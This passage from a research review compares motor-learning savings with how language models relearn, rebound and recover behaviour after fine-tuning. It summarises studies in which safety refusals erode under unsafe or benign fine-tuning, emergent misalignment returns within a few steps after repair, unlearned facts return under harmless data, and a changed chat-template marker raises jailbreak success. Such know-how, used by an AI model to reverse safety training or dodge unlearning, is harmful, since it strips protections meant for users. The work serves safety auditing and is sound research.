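The model had also only partly forgotten the facts. When relearning began, the learned facts were still ahead of the controls by 0.38 to 0.43 in log-odds, more than twice the savings. Zhou tried to remove this lead by overwriting the facts at a higher learning rate. That reduced it to 0.09 but ruined the model's ability to predict text, so savings measured there would have meant little. But the lead doesn't seem to cause the savings. By step 250 of the intermediate training, the lead had grown to between 1.1 and 1.5, and the savings were again 0.177.

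### Relearning a grammar and a language

In the invented-fact experiment, relearning began after 100 steps of other training. Luo and colleagues tracked the deleted rules of their artificial grammar for much longer. They took checkpoints from throughout the restricted fine-tuning, reset the optimiser and retrained each one on the full grammar. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the model's rule choices at a given level, compared with 50% in the full grammar.

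After the model had lost the behaviour but before it had lost the underlying representations, it relearned the upper three levels faster than a network with random weights learned them. The advantage was larger at higher levels. From the latest checkpoint, where the representations were gone, the model relearned only the top level faster. This fits the idea that retained representations speed up relearning, but the evidence comes from one run, and the comparison favours the fine-tuned network. It had already learned half of the rules at every level, while the random network had to learn the whole grammar.

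The bottom level took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, from every checkpoint. A random network learns this level within a few steps, while the fine-tuned network first has to undo the suppression of the deleted rules. Relearning at every level also slowed as fine-tuning went on, even while the representations were intact, because the deleted rules kept becoming less probable. The same could happen to refusals. Two models that both refuse 0% of harmful requests may have very different log-odds margins, so matching them at a 0% refusal rate would not give them equal starting points.

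The bilingual experiment had a better comparison model, one trained only on the language kept in fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues retrained their fine-tuned models on mixed text and measured how fast the removed language returned. French returned immediately in a model that had stopped producing it but still represented it, and much more slowly once the representations had deteriorated.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied how speech recognition networks forget a language, using international adoption as their model. Children adopted abroad may lose their first language completely and still relearn its sounds faster than other people as adults. Plantinga and colleagues trained networks with 109 million parameters to transcribe one language, then switched abruptly to another. After 4,000 updates in French, a network first trained on German predicted German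 text from German speech with 25.9% accuracy, compared with 25.4% when the audio was shuffled. By this measure, it had practically stopped understanding German.

When trained on German again, the networks that had learned German early needed 14.3% fewer steps to reach 70% accuracy than networks that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had learned English and then French, so having learned another language before French explains little of the advantage.

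The trace was mainly in the first four of the encoder's 12 layers, which process sound before the network distinguishes individual speech sounds. Swapping these layers between a network with early German and one without it narrowed the gap in relearning speed more than swapping later layers did. In the abstract, Plantinga and colleagues make the stronger claim that the advantage disappeared. They also kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, so the trace didn't survive merely because later updates became too small to erase it.

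More training in the first language didn't always leave a larger trace. Averaged over four language pairs, the trace was largest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates and slightly smaller after 8,400. The trace measures the similarity of internal representations, not relearning speed, so this result doesn't contradict the film-review and safety results. But assuming that savings keep growing as the first training gets longer is risky.

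### Savings in a simulated arm

Shahbazi and colleagues (2026), in *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, used the original motor task to study artificial networks. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, to move a simulated arm with six muscles. The networks then made reaches with no force field, with a clockwise field, with no field again, and with the clockwise field again. No input indicated whether the field was on, so the networks couldn't switch between two memories in response to a cue.

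The washout lasted 10,000 training batches, about three times as long as the first exposure to the field. Behaviour returned to its starting level, with an average sideways deviation that differed from the original by 0.1 mm. On the second exposure, the networks still made smaller errors from the start and improved faster. The original two-process model has trouble explaining savings after such a long washout.

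Larger networks were more likely to show savings. The proportion was 80% with 256 units and fell almost to chance with fewer than 32. Chance is about half, because a network counted as showing savings if it did better on its second exposure than on its first, by any amount. Larger networks have more ways to change their internal activity without changing the movement, so they have more room to keep something from earlier training.

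Shahbazi and colleagues found part of what remained after washout in the networks' activity before each movement, which had not fully returned to its original pattern although the muscle commands had. Pushing the activity further in the direction of this leftover shift reduced the errors on re-exposure, and pushing it the other way increased them until the benefit vanished. This shows that the shift contributes to the head start, but not that it causes the faster improvement afterwards, because they measured its effect before any retraining.

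A control experiment tested whether learning any force field would help. Networks that first learned an anticlockwise field, and then had a washout, showed no savings in the clockwise field. They began with larger errors than untrained networks because their earlier training had prepared them for the wrong force.

These networks do not fully explain savings in people. Shahbazi and colleagues point to recent experiments in which people relearned more slowly after a washout when only implicit learning was involved. The simulations do show that ordinary error-driven training can produce savings without a strategy, a context cue or a built-in slow state.

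### A slow state, a residue or a higher learning rate

These experiments bear on three explanations, which predict different things when the intervening training lasts longer or the new task changes.

| Explanation | After a longer reversal or washout | When learning the opposite task | When learning an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow state | Savings fade | Slower | Little change |
| Residue in unused directions | Savings last | Depends on overlap | Depends on overlap |
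| Higher sensitivity to all errors | Savings last | Faster | Faster |

In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut built a network with an explicit slow state. Each connection had two weights, one that changed slowly and kept what it learned and another that changed fast and decayed towards zero. After the network had learned a set of associations and later learning had blurred them, rehearsing a few of the originals restored the others too. During rehearsal, the fast weights temporarily cancelled the changes that later learning had made to the slow ones. The network resembles the motor model, in that both kinds of weight learn from the same error but differ in how well they retain what they learn.

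Standard language-model training has no such pair of weights, and nothing decayed in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. A direction in weight space that the reversal data affect only weakly could still act as a slow component. Huang and colleagues stopped the reversal as soon as the score reached its starting value, so such components had little time to reverse. The savings could also come from a residue in unused directions. Continuing the reversal at the same score would distinguish these explanations. A slow component would shrink and reduce the savings, but a residue would stay until gradient noise or weight decay gradually removed it.

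The results from the simulated arm favour a residue as the explanation, since the savings persisted after a long washout and part of the trace lay in activity that didn't affect the muscles. The results from the speech networks are also consistent with a residue, because the trace stopped shrinking after about 15,000 updates in the new language.

A general increase in learning rate fits the evidence worst. In people, Coltman and colleagues found that both error sensitivities had risen in a second session, and a network could change similarly if its first training increased the curvature. But learning the anticlockwise field gave no advantage in the clockwise one, learning a wrong answer didn't help with the right one, and early English helped little with German. Whatever changed was specific to the original task. The invented-fact and grammar experiments also reset the optimiser before relearning,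 so its leftover state can't explain the faster relearning there.

The network may still have become more sensitive to training on the old task specifically. If it keeps useful internal features, a small change in its later layers can restore the behaviour, so each training step on that task has a larger effect. In linear theory, this means the kernel for those examples has grown. This account predicts that savings would disappear once the representations deteriorated, as happened in the grammar and the bilingual model.

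An experimenter would have to match the models' outputs on every relearning example to tell changed sensitivity from leftover probabilities. If the kernel were fixed, two models matched this way would learn at the same speed. Zhou cites an experiment that comes close. Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a previously capable model to imitate one that had never had the capability, and the imitator still gained the capability faster than the model it imitated. Either the imitation was imperfect on the relevant examples or the network had kept features that didn't show in its outputs.

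The savings Zhou found also remained after a statistical adjustment for the facts' head start, but this doesn't rule out the head start as an explanation. The adjustment used the log-odds among eight possible answers, whereas relearning also depends on the probability the model gives to every other token. Two facts with the same log-odds can therefore produce different errors.

### Bringing unwanted behaviour back

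Savings don't depend on whether the behaviour is desirable. In their emergent-misalignment experiment, Huang and colleagues first trained models on harmful or incorrect advice, then on correct advice until the rate of misaligned answers returned to its starting level. When they trained the models on the bad advice again, the misbehaviour returned in full within a few steps, and it returned faster after a longer first exposure. A model that has been misaligned and then repaired is thus easier to misalign than one would expect from its answers, which is a reason for audits to measure how many training steps it takes to relearn the misbehaviour, as well as the model's current behaviour.

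Harmful abilities from pretraining might take even less training to restore, because pretraining lasts much longer than safety training. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used at most 1,024 steps of initial training. Huang and colleagues also limit their theory to behaviour learned in fine-tuning, because the kernel changes too much during pretraining.

Fast relearning is also a problem for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular content, such as private data or dangerous knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Several teams have found that a little fine-tuning on some of the removed content quickly brings back the rest, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can do so too.

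Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, examined which harmless data have this effect. They took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then fine-tuned it either on other questions about those ten or on questions that asked for different authors' full names in the same form as the forgotten questions. The questions about different authors restored the lost names far more readily, even though only the other set contained those names. With one unlearning method, the questions about the ten authors restored nothing even after many steps.

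This is strong evidence that the names were still in the model, since it could not have guessed an invented name from questions about someone else. It also suggests that unlearning had mainly blocked a way of answering, which questions of the same form restored. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues' models lost the ability to answer old questions before they lost the facts.

Earlier work had attributed such recovery to shared subject matter. Yoon and colleagues found that this work had trained for more steps on the more relevant datasets. With equal steps, the advantage of relevant data largely disappeared, and in one test even meaningless filler text restored about as much as text on the topic. When they reworded the content in many different ways before unlearning it, later fine-tuning on harmless data brought back much less.

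## Rebound and recovery without retraining

Papers on fine-tuning use words like "rebound" and "recovery" for two different events. In a rebound, a model quickly returns to its earlier behaviour because someone trains it on data that oppose the newer behaviour, or on unrelated data. In spontaneous recovery, the earlier behaviour returns although no training signal favours it. People's adaptation to the first force field returned in this way under the error clamp. Only spontaneous recovery is evidence for states that decay at different rates, but most of the evidence from language models is about rebound.

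### Elasticity and the size of the training data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of rebound. It calls a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour elasticity, and explains it through data compression. A model that gives a text the probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so lowering the loss on a dataset shortens its encoding. The paper treats pretraining, alignment training and later fine-tuning as the joint compression of three datasets with one code, which mainly suits the largest dataset.

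Suppose the pretraining dataset is $k$ times as large as the alignment dataset, and let $l$ be the size of the later data relative to the alignment dataset. Writing $\gamma$ for a normalised compression rate, their theorem holds for large $k$ and small $l$:

$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pre}}}{dl}\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides are proportional, up to constant factors. If the pretraining dataset is a thousand times larger than the alignment dataset, new data change the compression of the alignment dataset roughly a thousand times as fast as that of the pretraining dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs connected end to end, where dataset size corresponds to stiffness and the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

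The theorem gives a ratio between two rates, which is not enough to predict how much safety a model will lose. It assumes that the model learns all three datasets as one mixture, whereas in fine-tuning the model trains on the newest data last and alone. In the proof, the rate for the alignment dataset also shrinks roughly as $1/k$, so more pretraining should make alignment change less for a given amount of new data. Ji and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments. The sign of the theorem's derivatives is also puzzling. The normalised rate is a constant minus the code length per token, so positive derivatives mean that both datasets become slightly easier to compress, yet Ji and colleagues interpret them as a loss.

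The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their scores fell faster after a small amount of unsafe data and ended up lower than those of models trained on fewer. The fall then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast part to a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour when it has moved far from it, and the slow part to its tendency to resist change when it is already close to that behaviour.

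Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. Checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same trend as pretraining grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. On film reviews, Ji and colleagues also found rebound with DPO, with a 72-billion-parameter model, and with the negative reviews before the positive ones.

A single exponential also falls fast and then levels off, so the curves don't require two mechanisms. Larger models may simply learn more from each unsafe example, which would make their scores drop faster at first without any pull from pretraining.

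In another experiment, Ji and colleagues tested the pull more directly. They saved a checkpoint after each third of a fine-tuning run, collected its answers to new prompts, and then trained the checkpoints on each other's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. For safety data, the differences ranged from 0.3% to 17%. But the loss would also be lower without any pull if the earlier checkpoints gave more predictable answers, because the average loss on sampled text can't fall below the text's own unpredictability unless the model memorises it.

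### Harmless data and the pretrained model

Fine-tuning on unsafe examples makes a model less safe whether or not the model also tends to revert to its pretrained behaviour, so harmless data make a fairer test of that tendency. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 Dolly examples, chosen by the size of the gradient each produced in the original model. They then measured how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities were from those of the pretrained model and the safety-trained one, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

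With large-gradient examples, Llama ended up 0.51 from the pretrained model and 0.14 from the safety-trained one. With medium-gradient examples, the distances were 0.68 and 0.06. Qwen showed the same pattern, and in both models the attack success rate was about three times as high after the large-gradient examples. This gives some support for elasticity, since larger steps in an arbitrary direction would probably have taken the models further from both the pretrained and safety-trained versions.

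However, the movement may have more to do with style than with safety. The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's wordy style. Learning to answer briefly could make a chat model resemble its base model in brevity alone. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the examples' gradients lined up with the direction from the safety-trained weights to the pretrained ones. Large-gradient examples lined up slightly better than medium ones in parts of the last layer (a cosine similarity of 0.119 against 0.104 in one part of Qwen), but there was no difference in the middle layers. They call this evidence preliminary.

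### The rebound force and the driving force

Huang and colleagues explain rebound without reference to the size of the datasets. They start from the formula that accounted for faster relearning, in which the change in the total probability $S$ of safe answers depends on the training error $p-\pi$. Splitting this error into two forces gives, in the same single-token case,

$$\Delta S = \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{(\pi^{+}-\pi^{-})\cdot p}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\,c^{+}+(1-S)\,c^{-}}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big].$$

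As before, $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ are the model's probabilities within the safe and the unsafe answers. The numbers $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$ are the sums of the squares of these probabilities and measure how concentrated the answers are. For example, $c^{+}$ is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it spreads its refusals evenly over ten wordings.

The driving force is positive when the training data resemble the model's safe answers more than its unsafe ones. The rebound force depends only on the model, and it lowers $S$ when safe answers dominate and raises it when unsafe answers do. For a model with $S = 0.9$ that spreads its unsafe answers evenly over ten wordings, the rebound force is −0.89 if the model has a single refusal but only −0.08 if it has ten equally likely refusals. Experiments with more and less varied refusals are consistent with this difference.

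The pretrained model doesn't appear in the formula for the rebound force, although the name suggests a pull towards it. The force is zero where $S\,c^{+} = (1-S)\,c^{-}$. If safe and unsafe answers are equally concentrated, this happens at $S = 0.5$, whatever the model did before its safety training. The rebound and driving forces are both parts of the ordinary training error, $p-\pi$, so the rebound force can't act without training. When the training data have the same distribution as the model's own answers, the two forces cancel exactly and the score doesn't change.

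In the experiments, safety-trained models quickly returned to their starting score when trained on unsafe data, whether the safety training had lasted 128 or 1,024 steps. Misalignment was just as easy to reverse, with a few steps on correct advice removing most of the misbehaviour caused by training on harmful or incorrect advice. These results and the reversed film-review experiment of Ji and colleagues show that rebound is not limited to safety training. A pull towards pretraining would explain rebound in both directions, but so would the simpler idea that recently trained behaviour is easy to overwrite.

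Huang and colleagues also tried reversing the safety training by training on Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions. They reasoned that data unrelated to safety would have only a small driving force and leave the rebound force to act. Safety did fall, but all their models had been through a warm-up on Alpaca just before the safety training, so this stage may have restored what they had learned from it. In the full theory, the kernel also multiplies both forces, so data with little connection to harmful prompts should weaken the rebound force as well as the driving force.

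Huang and colleagues also point out that a pull towards the pretraining distribution can't by itself explain the trace of safety training at their matched checkpoints, since log-probability measures compression.

### Does longer training make reversal faster?

The motor model predicts that unlearning is fastest after short training. Ji and colleagues report that more thoroughly aligned models fall faster, and Huang and colleagues find a rapid return whatever the duration. These statements look incompatible, but they concern different quantities. The motor model itself gives different answers depending on the measure, as a calculation with its fitted values shows:

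| Measure | After 10 training trials | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Output before reversal | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Drop in the first opposite trial | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| The same drop as a share of the output | 106% | 61% |
| Opposite trials needed to reach zero | 1 | 4 |
| Drop over five trials without force | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| The same drop as a share of the output | 84% | 52% |

The learner with more training loses slightly more in absolute terms, but the learner with less training loses a far larger share of what it had learned. Ji and colleagues compared scores after fixed amounts of unsafe data, which is closest to measuring the absolute drop. A model that starts with a higher score has further to fall, so a steeper initial drop after more safety training doesn't contradict the motor model.

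The lower final scores are harder to reconcile. In the motor model, two learners who go through the same trials keep the same order. Here the gap between them starts at 0.32 and is still 0.29 after five trials, whether those trials have no force or the opposite force. A single process with constant sensitivity also keeps the order. If more safety training really leaves a model less safe after the same unsafe data, the extra training must have changed something besides the strength of the behaviour. It could have concentrated the refusals on fewer wordings, which would increase the rebound force, or raised the error sensitivity. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with benign fine-tuning, by contrast, models with more safety data were somewhat safer after the same 25 steps.

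A single process is enough to explain why the duration of safety training hardly mattered in Huang and colleagues' plot of the safe-answer rate over time. With the same single process as before (cross-entropy loss, no decay and $\eta\phi^2 = 0.3$), safety training raises the log-odds margin to about 3.6 in 128 steps and 5.7 in 1,024 steps, which correspond to refusal probabilities of 97% and 99.7%. Reversal training then brings the margin back to zero in about 15 and 22 steps, respectively. Eight times as much safety training delays the reversal by only seven steps, because each extra refusal example raises the margin by less than the one before. On a plot of the safe-answer rate, the two curves would start near the top and fall almost together.

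The motor model's prediction is about a time constant, which neither team estimated. Estimating one would require measuring log-odds margins at closely spaced steps, and probably shorter first stages. The shortest first stages, 1,000 examples for Ji and colleagues and 128 steps for Huang and colleagues, may already count as long training.

### What an error clamp would be in fine-tuning

Rebound experiments can't reveal spontaneous recovery, because the second round of training supplies an error. A clamp would have to favour neither safe nor unsafe answers, whatever the model currently does. Simply waiting has no effect, since the weights of a stored checkpoint don't change. The possible procedures differ in how close they come to a zero error:

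| Procedure | Training signal for safety | What could look like recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | Exactly zero | A pull towards safety-trained weights |
| Fresh samples of the model's own answers | Zero on average | Sampling at a low temperature |
| Neutral text | Unknown, through shared weights | Text that happens to favour refusal |

With weight decay alone, the experimenter switches off the loss and lets the optimiser shrink the weights. This is the cleanest clamp, but standard decay shrinks almost all weights by the same fraction, and the linear model predicts no recovery when the fast and slow processes have equal retention. Decay also shrinks the weights learned in pretraining, which could change the safety score for reasons unrelated to earlier safety training. The experiment would therefore need a control model with the same safety score but no earlier safety training.

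Training on the model's own answers imitates the virtual walls of the motor experiment more closely, because the target moves with the output. For any model $\pi$, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = 0.$$

Individual batches still have random gradients, which Adam would turn into nearly full-sized steps, so large batches and plain gradient descent would work better. The experimenter must also draw fresh samples at every step, because reused samples become a fixed target, and training will correct any recovery as if it were an error.

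The sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely answers, must be exactly 1. If a model can only refuse or comply, and it refuses a prompt 62% of the time at a temperature of 1, it refuses 67% of the time at 0.7. Training on the samples drawn at 0.7 would make refusal more likely, which would look like recovery.

Neutral text is the easiest option but the least like a clamp, because a training step on ordinary text can move the safety margin in either direction through shared weights. Benign fine-tuning is a form of training on neutral text, and it often lowers safety.

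The loss of refusals under benign fine-tuning resembles spontaneous recovery of the older behaviour, but it depends more on the content of the data than on the number of steps. Pretraining first taught the model at length to continue any text, safety training briefly reversed this, and benign data contain nothing about refusing. In the motor model, the older behaviour would now return as the newer one decayed. With weight decay close to zero, however, safety training doesn't fade by itself. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues found that 300 steps on ordinary instructions left refusals almost intact, while training on harmless examples that the model had tended to refuse weakened them. A decay with every step would have weakened refusals in both cases.

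### The stability gap

In continual learning, a network learns one task after another, and its accuracy on old tasks can seem to recover. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested image classifiers after every training step instead of only at the end of each task. When a new task began, accuracy on the old ones fell sharply and then partly recovered, which they call the stability gap. On a benchmark with 20 tasks, average accuracy at the end was 33%, but the lowest accuracy each old task reached along the way averaged 0.5%.

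The gap grew when the tasks differed more. In one experiment, each new task showed the same handwritten digits at a different angle. The lowest accuracy on old tasks was 94.3% with rotations of 10 degrees between tasks and 69.2% with rotations of 80 degrees. Average accuracy at the end, the usual measure, differed by only 6.6 points between the two settings.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* describes the stability gap as recovery without replay, but De Lange and colleagues studied methods that protect old tasks. Some replay stored examples, some penalise changes in the network's outputs, and others pull important weights towards their old values. When training switches to a new task, the network already performs well on the old one, so the gradient protecting the old task is close to zero and the new task moves the weights almost unopposed. As the network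 drifts, the protective gradient grows and the network relearns the old task. Plain fine-tuning has no such gradient, so this explanation gives no reason to expect recovery there.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that the drop occurs even when the network trains on all the old data together with the new, so missing data doesn't explain it. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) notes that other researchers have seen it in continued pretraining of language models and between tasks drawn from the same distribution. A developer who mixes refusals into the fine-tuning data could therefore still have an unsafe model for part of the run, and a test at the end wouldn't show it.

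*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to showing recovery without replay. After a switch to a new task, all four algorithms lost performance on earlier ones and then regained some or all of it. Control runs that kept the optimiser's state and stored experience across the switch gave the same result. This implies that the main runs started each task without the old experience, in which case replay can't explain their recovery. The new task may still have helped by training skills that the old one also needed.

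The paper also tested the weights on straight lines between successive checkpoints. For two of the algorithms, average performance on the first task dropped sharply during training but stayed close to its checkpoint level along these lines. Their weights had left a region that works for the first task and then returned to it. Performance can recover in this way without a stored slow state, because the training path only has to lead back to that region.

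### Recovery before an article comes round again

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found that a language model trained on documents in a repeating order can partly recover a forgotten document before training on it again. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a small open model, on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten gradient steps on each article, and went through the sequence five times. During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until about the sixtieth article and then fell. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten since last training on it. When they shuffled the other articles in every pass, the loss kept rising until the first article returned.

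This anticipatory recovery was stronger in larger models and appeared even when training started from random weights. The main experiments used plain gradient descent, so it didn't require momentum. Yang and colleagues found that training on an article also lowered the loss on its neighbours in the sequence. The effect was nearly as large for the article before as for the one after, so the model had apparently not learned which article comes next. Neighbouring articles had become close together in the model's weights, so training on the last few articles before the first one moved the weights back towards where they had been when the model last trained on the first article.

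They reproduced the effect in a toy model with fast and slow weights. In its simplest version, each article $i$ is a vector $x_i$, a slow matrix $P$ maps it to a representation, and a fast vector $w$ has to match that representation. When article $i$ arrives, the slow matrix takes a small step and the fast vector then jumps to the exact solution:

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha\,(P x_i - w)\,x_i^{\top}, \qquad w \leftarrow P x_i.$$

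At the start of the step, $w$ still holds the representation of the previous article. The slow matrix therefore moves the new article's representation a little towards that of the previous one. Over many passes, the representations form a circle in the order of the sequence, and $w$ approaches each article's representation before the article arrives.

The toy model has two learning speeds, like the motor model, but neither part decays. Recovery happens because training on other articles moves the fast vector, so recovery would stop if that training stopped. Under an error clamp, the loss would stay where it was. Anticipatory recovery could still confound a safety experiment. Someone who repeatedly trains a model on the same batches in a fixed order might see refusals return just before the batch that teaches them. Shuffling the batches would remove this effect.

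### Old facts that partly return

Several kinds of suppressed knowledge have returned during training on other data. Fazel and colleagues saw deleted facts return in their knowledge-graph models, and Yoon and colleagues saw unlearned names return. In both cases, the new data was similar enough to the suppressed knowledge to bring it back, so neither is spontaneous recovery.

Zhou's experiment with invented facts comes closest. While the model trained on a stream of new facts, the log-odds lead of learned facts over control facts shrank to about 0.4 around step 100, then grew to at least 1.1 by step 250. Zhou tested every 25 steps, and sparser checkpoints would have missed the low point. The control facts went through the same stream, so the lead excludes any effect that helped all facts equally.

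But training continued throughout, so the error was never zero. Learning the new facts may have restored a general ability to retrieve facts, which would help only with facts the model had learned before. Zheng and colleagues' models may have regained some accuracy on old questions for the same reason. To test this with a clamp, one could start from the checkpoint at step 100 and train the model on fresh samples of its own text instead of new facts. If the lead still grew, the return would be spontaneous recovery. If it stayed at 0.4, the new facts had caused the return.

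## Interference and the order of training stages

Developers decide how much safety training a model gets and where in the training sequence it comes. In the two-process model, these choices have different effects on behaviour right after training and on later behaviour. Several teams have varied the timing of safety data in language model training, so their results can be roughly compared with the equations.

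### Dose and order in the equations

With the constants fitted in 2006, ten training trials bring the output to 0.43, of which the slow state contributes only 0.13. After ten more trials without error, the output falls to 0.12. Long training brings the output to 0.75, and it falls to 0.58 after the same ten trials without error. Short training therefore has more than half the immediate effect of long training but only about a fifth of the lasting effect.

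Order matters too. Suppose that a learner has 100 trials with a target of +1 and ten with a target of −1:

| Schedule | Output at the end | Slow state at the end | Output after ten trials without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trials towards +1, then 10 towards −1 | −0.15 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10 trials towards −1, then 100 towards +1 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

When the ten opposite trials come last, they make the output negative, but a single trial without error makes it positive again. If they come first instead, they barely change the final output, which is close to the 0.70 that the 100 trials alone would give.

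Spreading the training out also helps retention a little. If five error-free trials follow each of the ten training trials, the output after the last training trial is only 0.34, but ten trials later it is still 0.14, compared with 0.12 without the gaps. The fast state fades during the gaps, so each new training trial starts with a larger error for the slow state to learn from.

The benefit of gaps depends on decay, and weights barely decay in most fine-tuning. Order can still matter without decay if the fast and slow parts each learn from their own error. With the rates used earlier (0.3 and 0.02 per step), the average of the two parts ends at −0.21 after 100 steps towards +1 and then ten towards −1, but at 0.92 if the ten steps come first. In the first case, the slow part is still at 0.53, but this doesn't show in the average until further training moves the fast part.

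Both versions roughly predict that a language model's safety score right after training will mostly reflect the last training stage, and that the amount of earlier safety training will matter more for how much safety behaviour survives later fine-tuning.

### One fast state and several slow ones

The original model can't learn two opposing tasks, because each trial of one task erases some of the other. People can, under the right conditions, and researchers call this dual adaptation. To explain it, Lee and Schweighofer (2009), in *Dual adaptation supports a parallel architecture of motor memory*, proposed one fast state and several slow states, with a contextual cue selecting the slow state in use. If $c$ is the current cue, then

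$$x(n) = x_f(n) + x_s^{(c)}(n), \qquad x_s^{(k)}(n+1) = A_s\,x_s^{(k)}(n) + B_s\,\delta_{kc}\,e(n).$$

The factor $\delta_{kc}$ is 1 for the slow state for the current cue and 0 for the others. Every slow state decays on every trial, but only the selected one learns. The fast state learns from all errors, so when opposing fields alternate, the errors push it in opposite directions and it contributes little.

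With the 2006 constants and two opposite fields presented in random order, the slow states settle at about 0.56 and −0.56. If the learner has 100 trials of one field and then 100 of the other, the first slow state reaches 0.55, then decays to 0.25 during the second block. The extended model therefore predicts that training in blocks weakens the memory of the first field without erasing it.

Human experiments show a larger difference between the schedules. Earlier studies had concluded that people can't learn two opposing force fields together, even with cues. In 2004, Osu, Hirai and colleagues reported in *Random presentation enables subjects to adapt to two opposing forces* that people can if they get cues and the fields switch randomly and often.

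A possible reason is that learners must first discover that the cue matters, and in a block the cue never changes. Plain gradient descent shows the same effect without decay or different speeds. Suppose the output is the sum of a shared weight and a weight for the current cue, both equally sensitive, and the target is +1 under cue A and −1 under cue B. In mixed training, the changes to the shared weight cancel, the cue weights go to +1 and −1, and the model learns both tasks perfectly. In blocked training, learning A first raises the shared weight and A's own weight to 0.5 each. Training on B must then lower the output from 0.5 to −1. The shared weight takes half of that change and ends at −0.25, which leaves the output under cue A at only 0.25. If the shared weight is nine times as sensitive as the cue weights, the output under A ends at −0.71, so when the cue is weak, training on B can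 almost reverse what the model learned on A.

Cues differ in strength. In *Differential contributions of implicit and explicit learning mechanisms to various contextual cues*, Ayala and Henriques (2021) rotated a cursor clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a cue. People learned both rotations when the cue was a movement they made themselves, but not when a device moved their hand or the cue was a static image.

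According to a Japanese grant report, the *2009 Fiscal Year Final Research Report*, people learned two opposing tasks better in random order than when the tasks alternated every trial or every two trials. The extended model predicts only a small advantage for random order, with an output of about 0.56 compared with 0.53 for strict alternation.

Mixing can also help when the tasks don't conflict. *Random Practice Enhances Retention and Spatial Transfer in Force Field Adaptation* compared people who practised reaches in different directions in random order with people who practised one direction at a time (the blocked group). The random group adapted more slowly but reached the same level by the end and retained more. The fitted fast process had higher error sensitivity in the blocked group, which is consistent with blocked practice favouring quick but short-lived learning.

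It is doubtful that there is only one fast state. In *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation*, Forano and Franklin (2020) had 20 people always reach in the same place while a screen showed the movement 10 cm to the left or right. They paired each displayed position with one of two opposite fields, and taught participants to compensate for about 80% of both. They then swapped the fields until the learned compensation had disappeared, and finished with an error clamp. If there is only one fast state, a washout has to reverse the learning in the slow states, so no compensation should return. But compensation for the original fields returned in 17 of the 19 people whose washout had succeeded, and it hardly declined afterwards.

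Of the twelve models Forano and Franklin compared, the best had a separate fast state for each cue and a third, "ultraslow" speed. They point out that the recovery alone doesn't require two fast states, since an ultraslow state below the slow one can also produce it. The fits are also not very precise. Typical retention factors for the fast and slow states were exactly 0.50 and 0.95, which look like the limits of the range the fitting procedure searched. The ultraslow state kept about 99.99% of its value per trial, which is much closer to the retention of a network's weights than the retention of the 2006 slow state was.

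### Templates as cues

The chat template, the fixed text that marks whether the user or the assistant is speaking, is an obvious candidate for a cue in a language model. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on it. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of their pretraining documents, in which an assistant judges the preceding text by a written set of values, the constitution. A special marker showed the change of speaker, and the same marker introduced the assistant's answers in post-training.

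Replacing the marker with the ordinary word "assistant" at test time made all the models much more likely to give harmful answers to adversarial prompts (jailbreaks), but it hardly changed the values they expressed in multiple-choice dilemmas. In the extended motor model's terms, refusal behaves like a state that the marker selects, while values behave like a shared state. A simpler explanation is that an unfamiliar format disrupts whatever the model learned last and in a narrow setting. To show that the marker really selects a state, an experimenter would have to train opposite behaviours under two templates and check that reversing one leaves the other intact.

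The values from pretraining improved choices in the dilemmas only if the post-training answers sounded like the same assistant. Using the pretraining marker in post-training made little difference. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing articles 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while a model without the comments never cited them. Post-training can therefore bring out something a model learned much earlier, even if it is absent from the new data.

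### Safety data from the start

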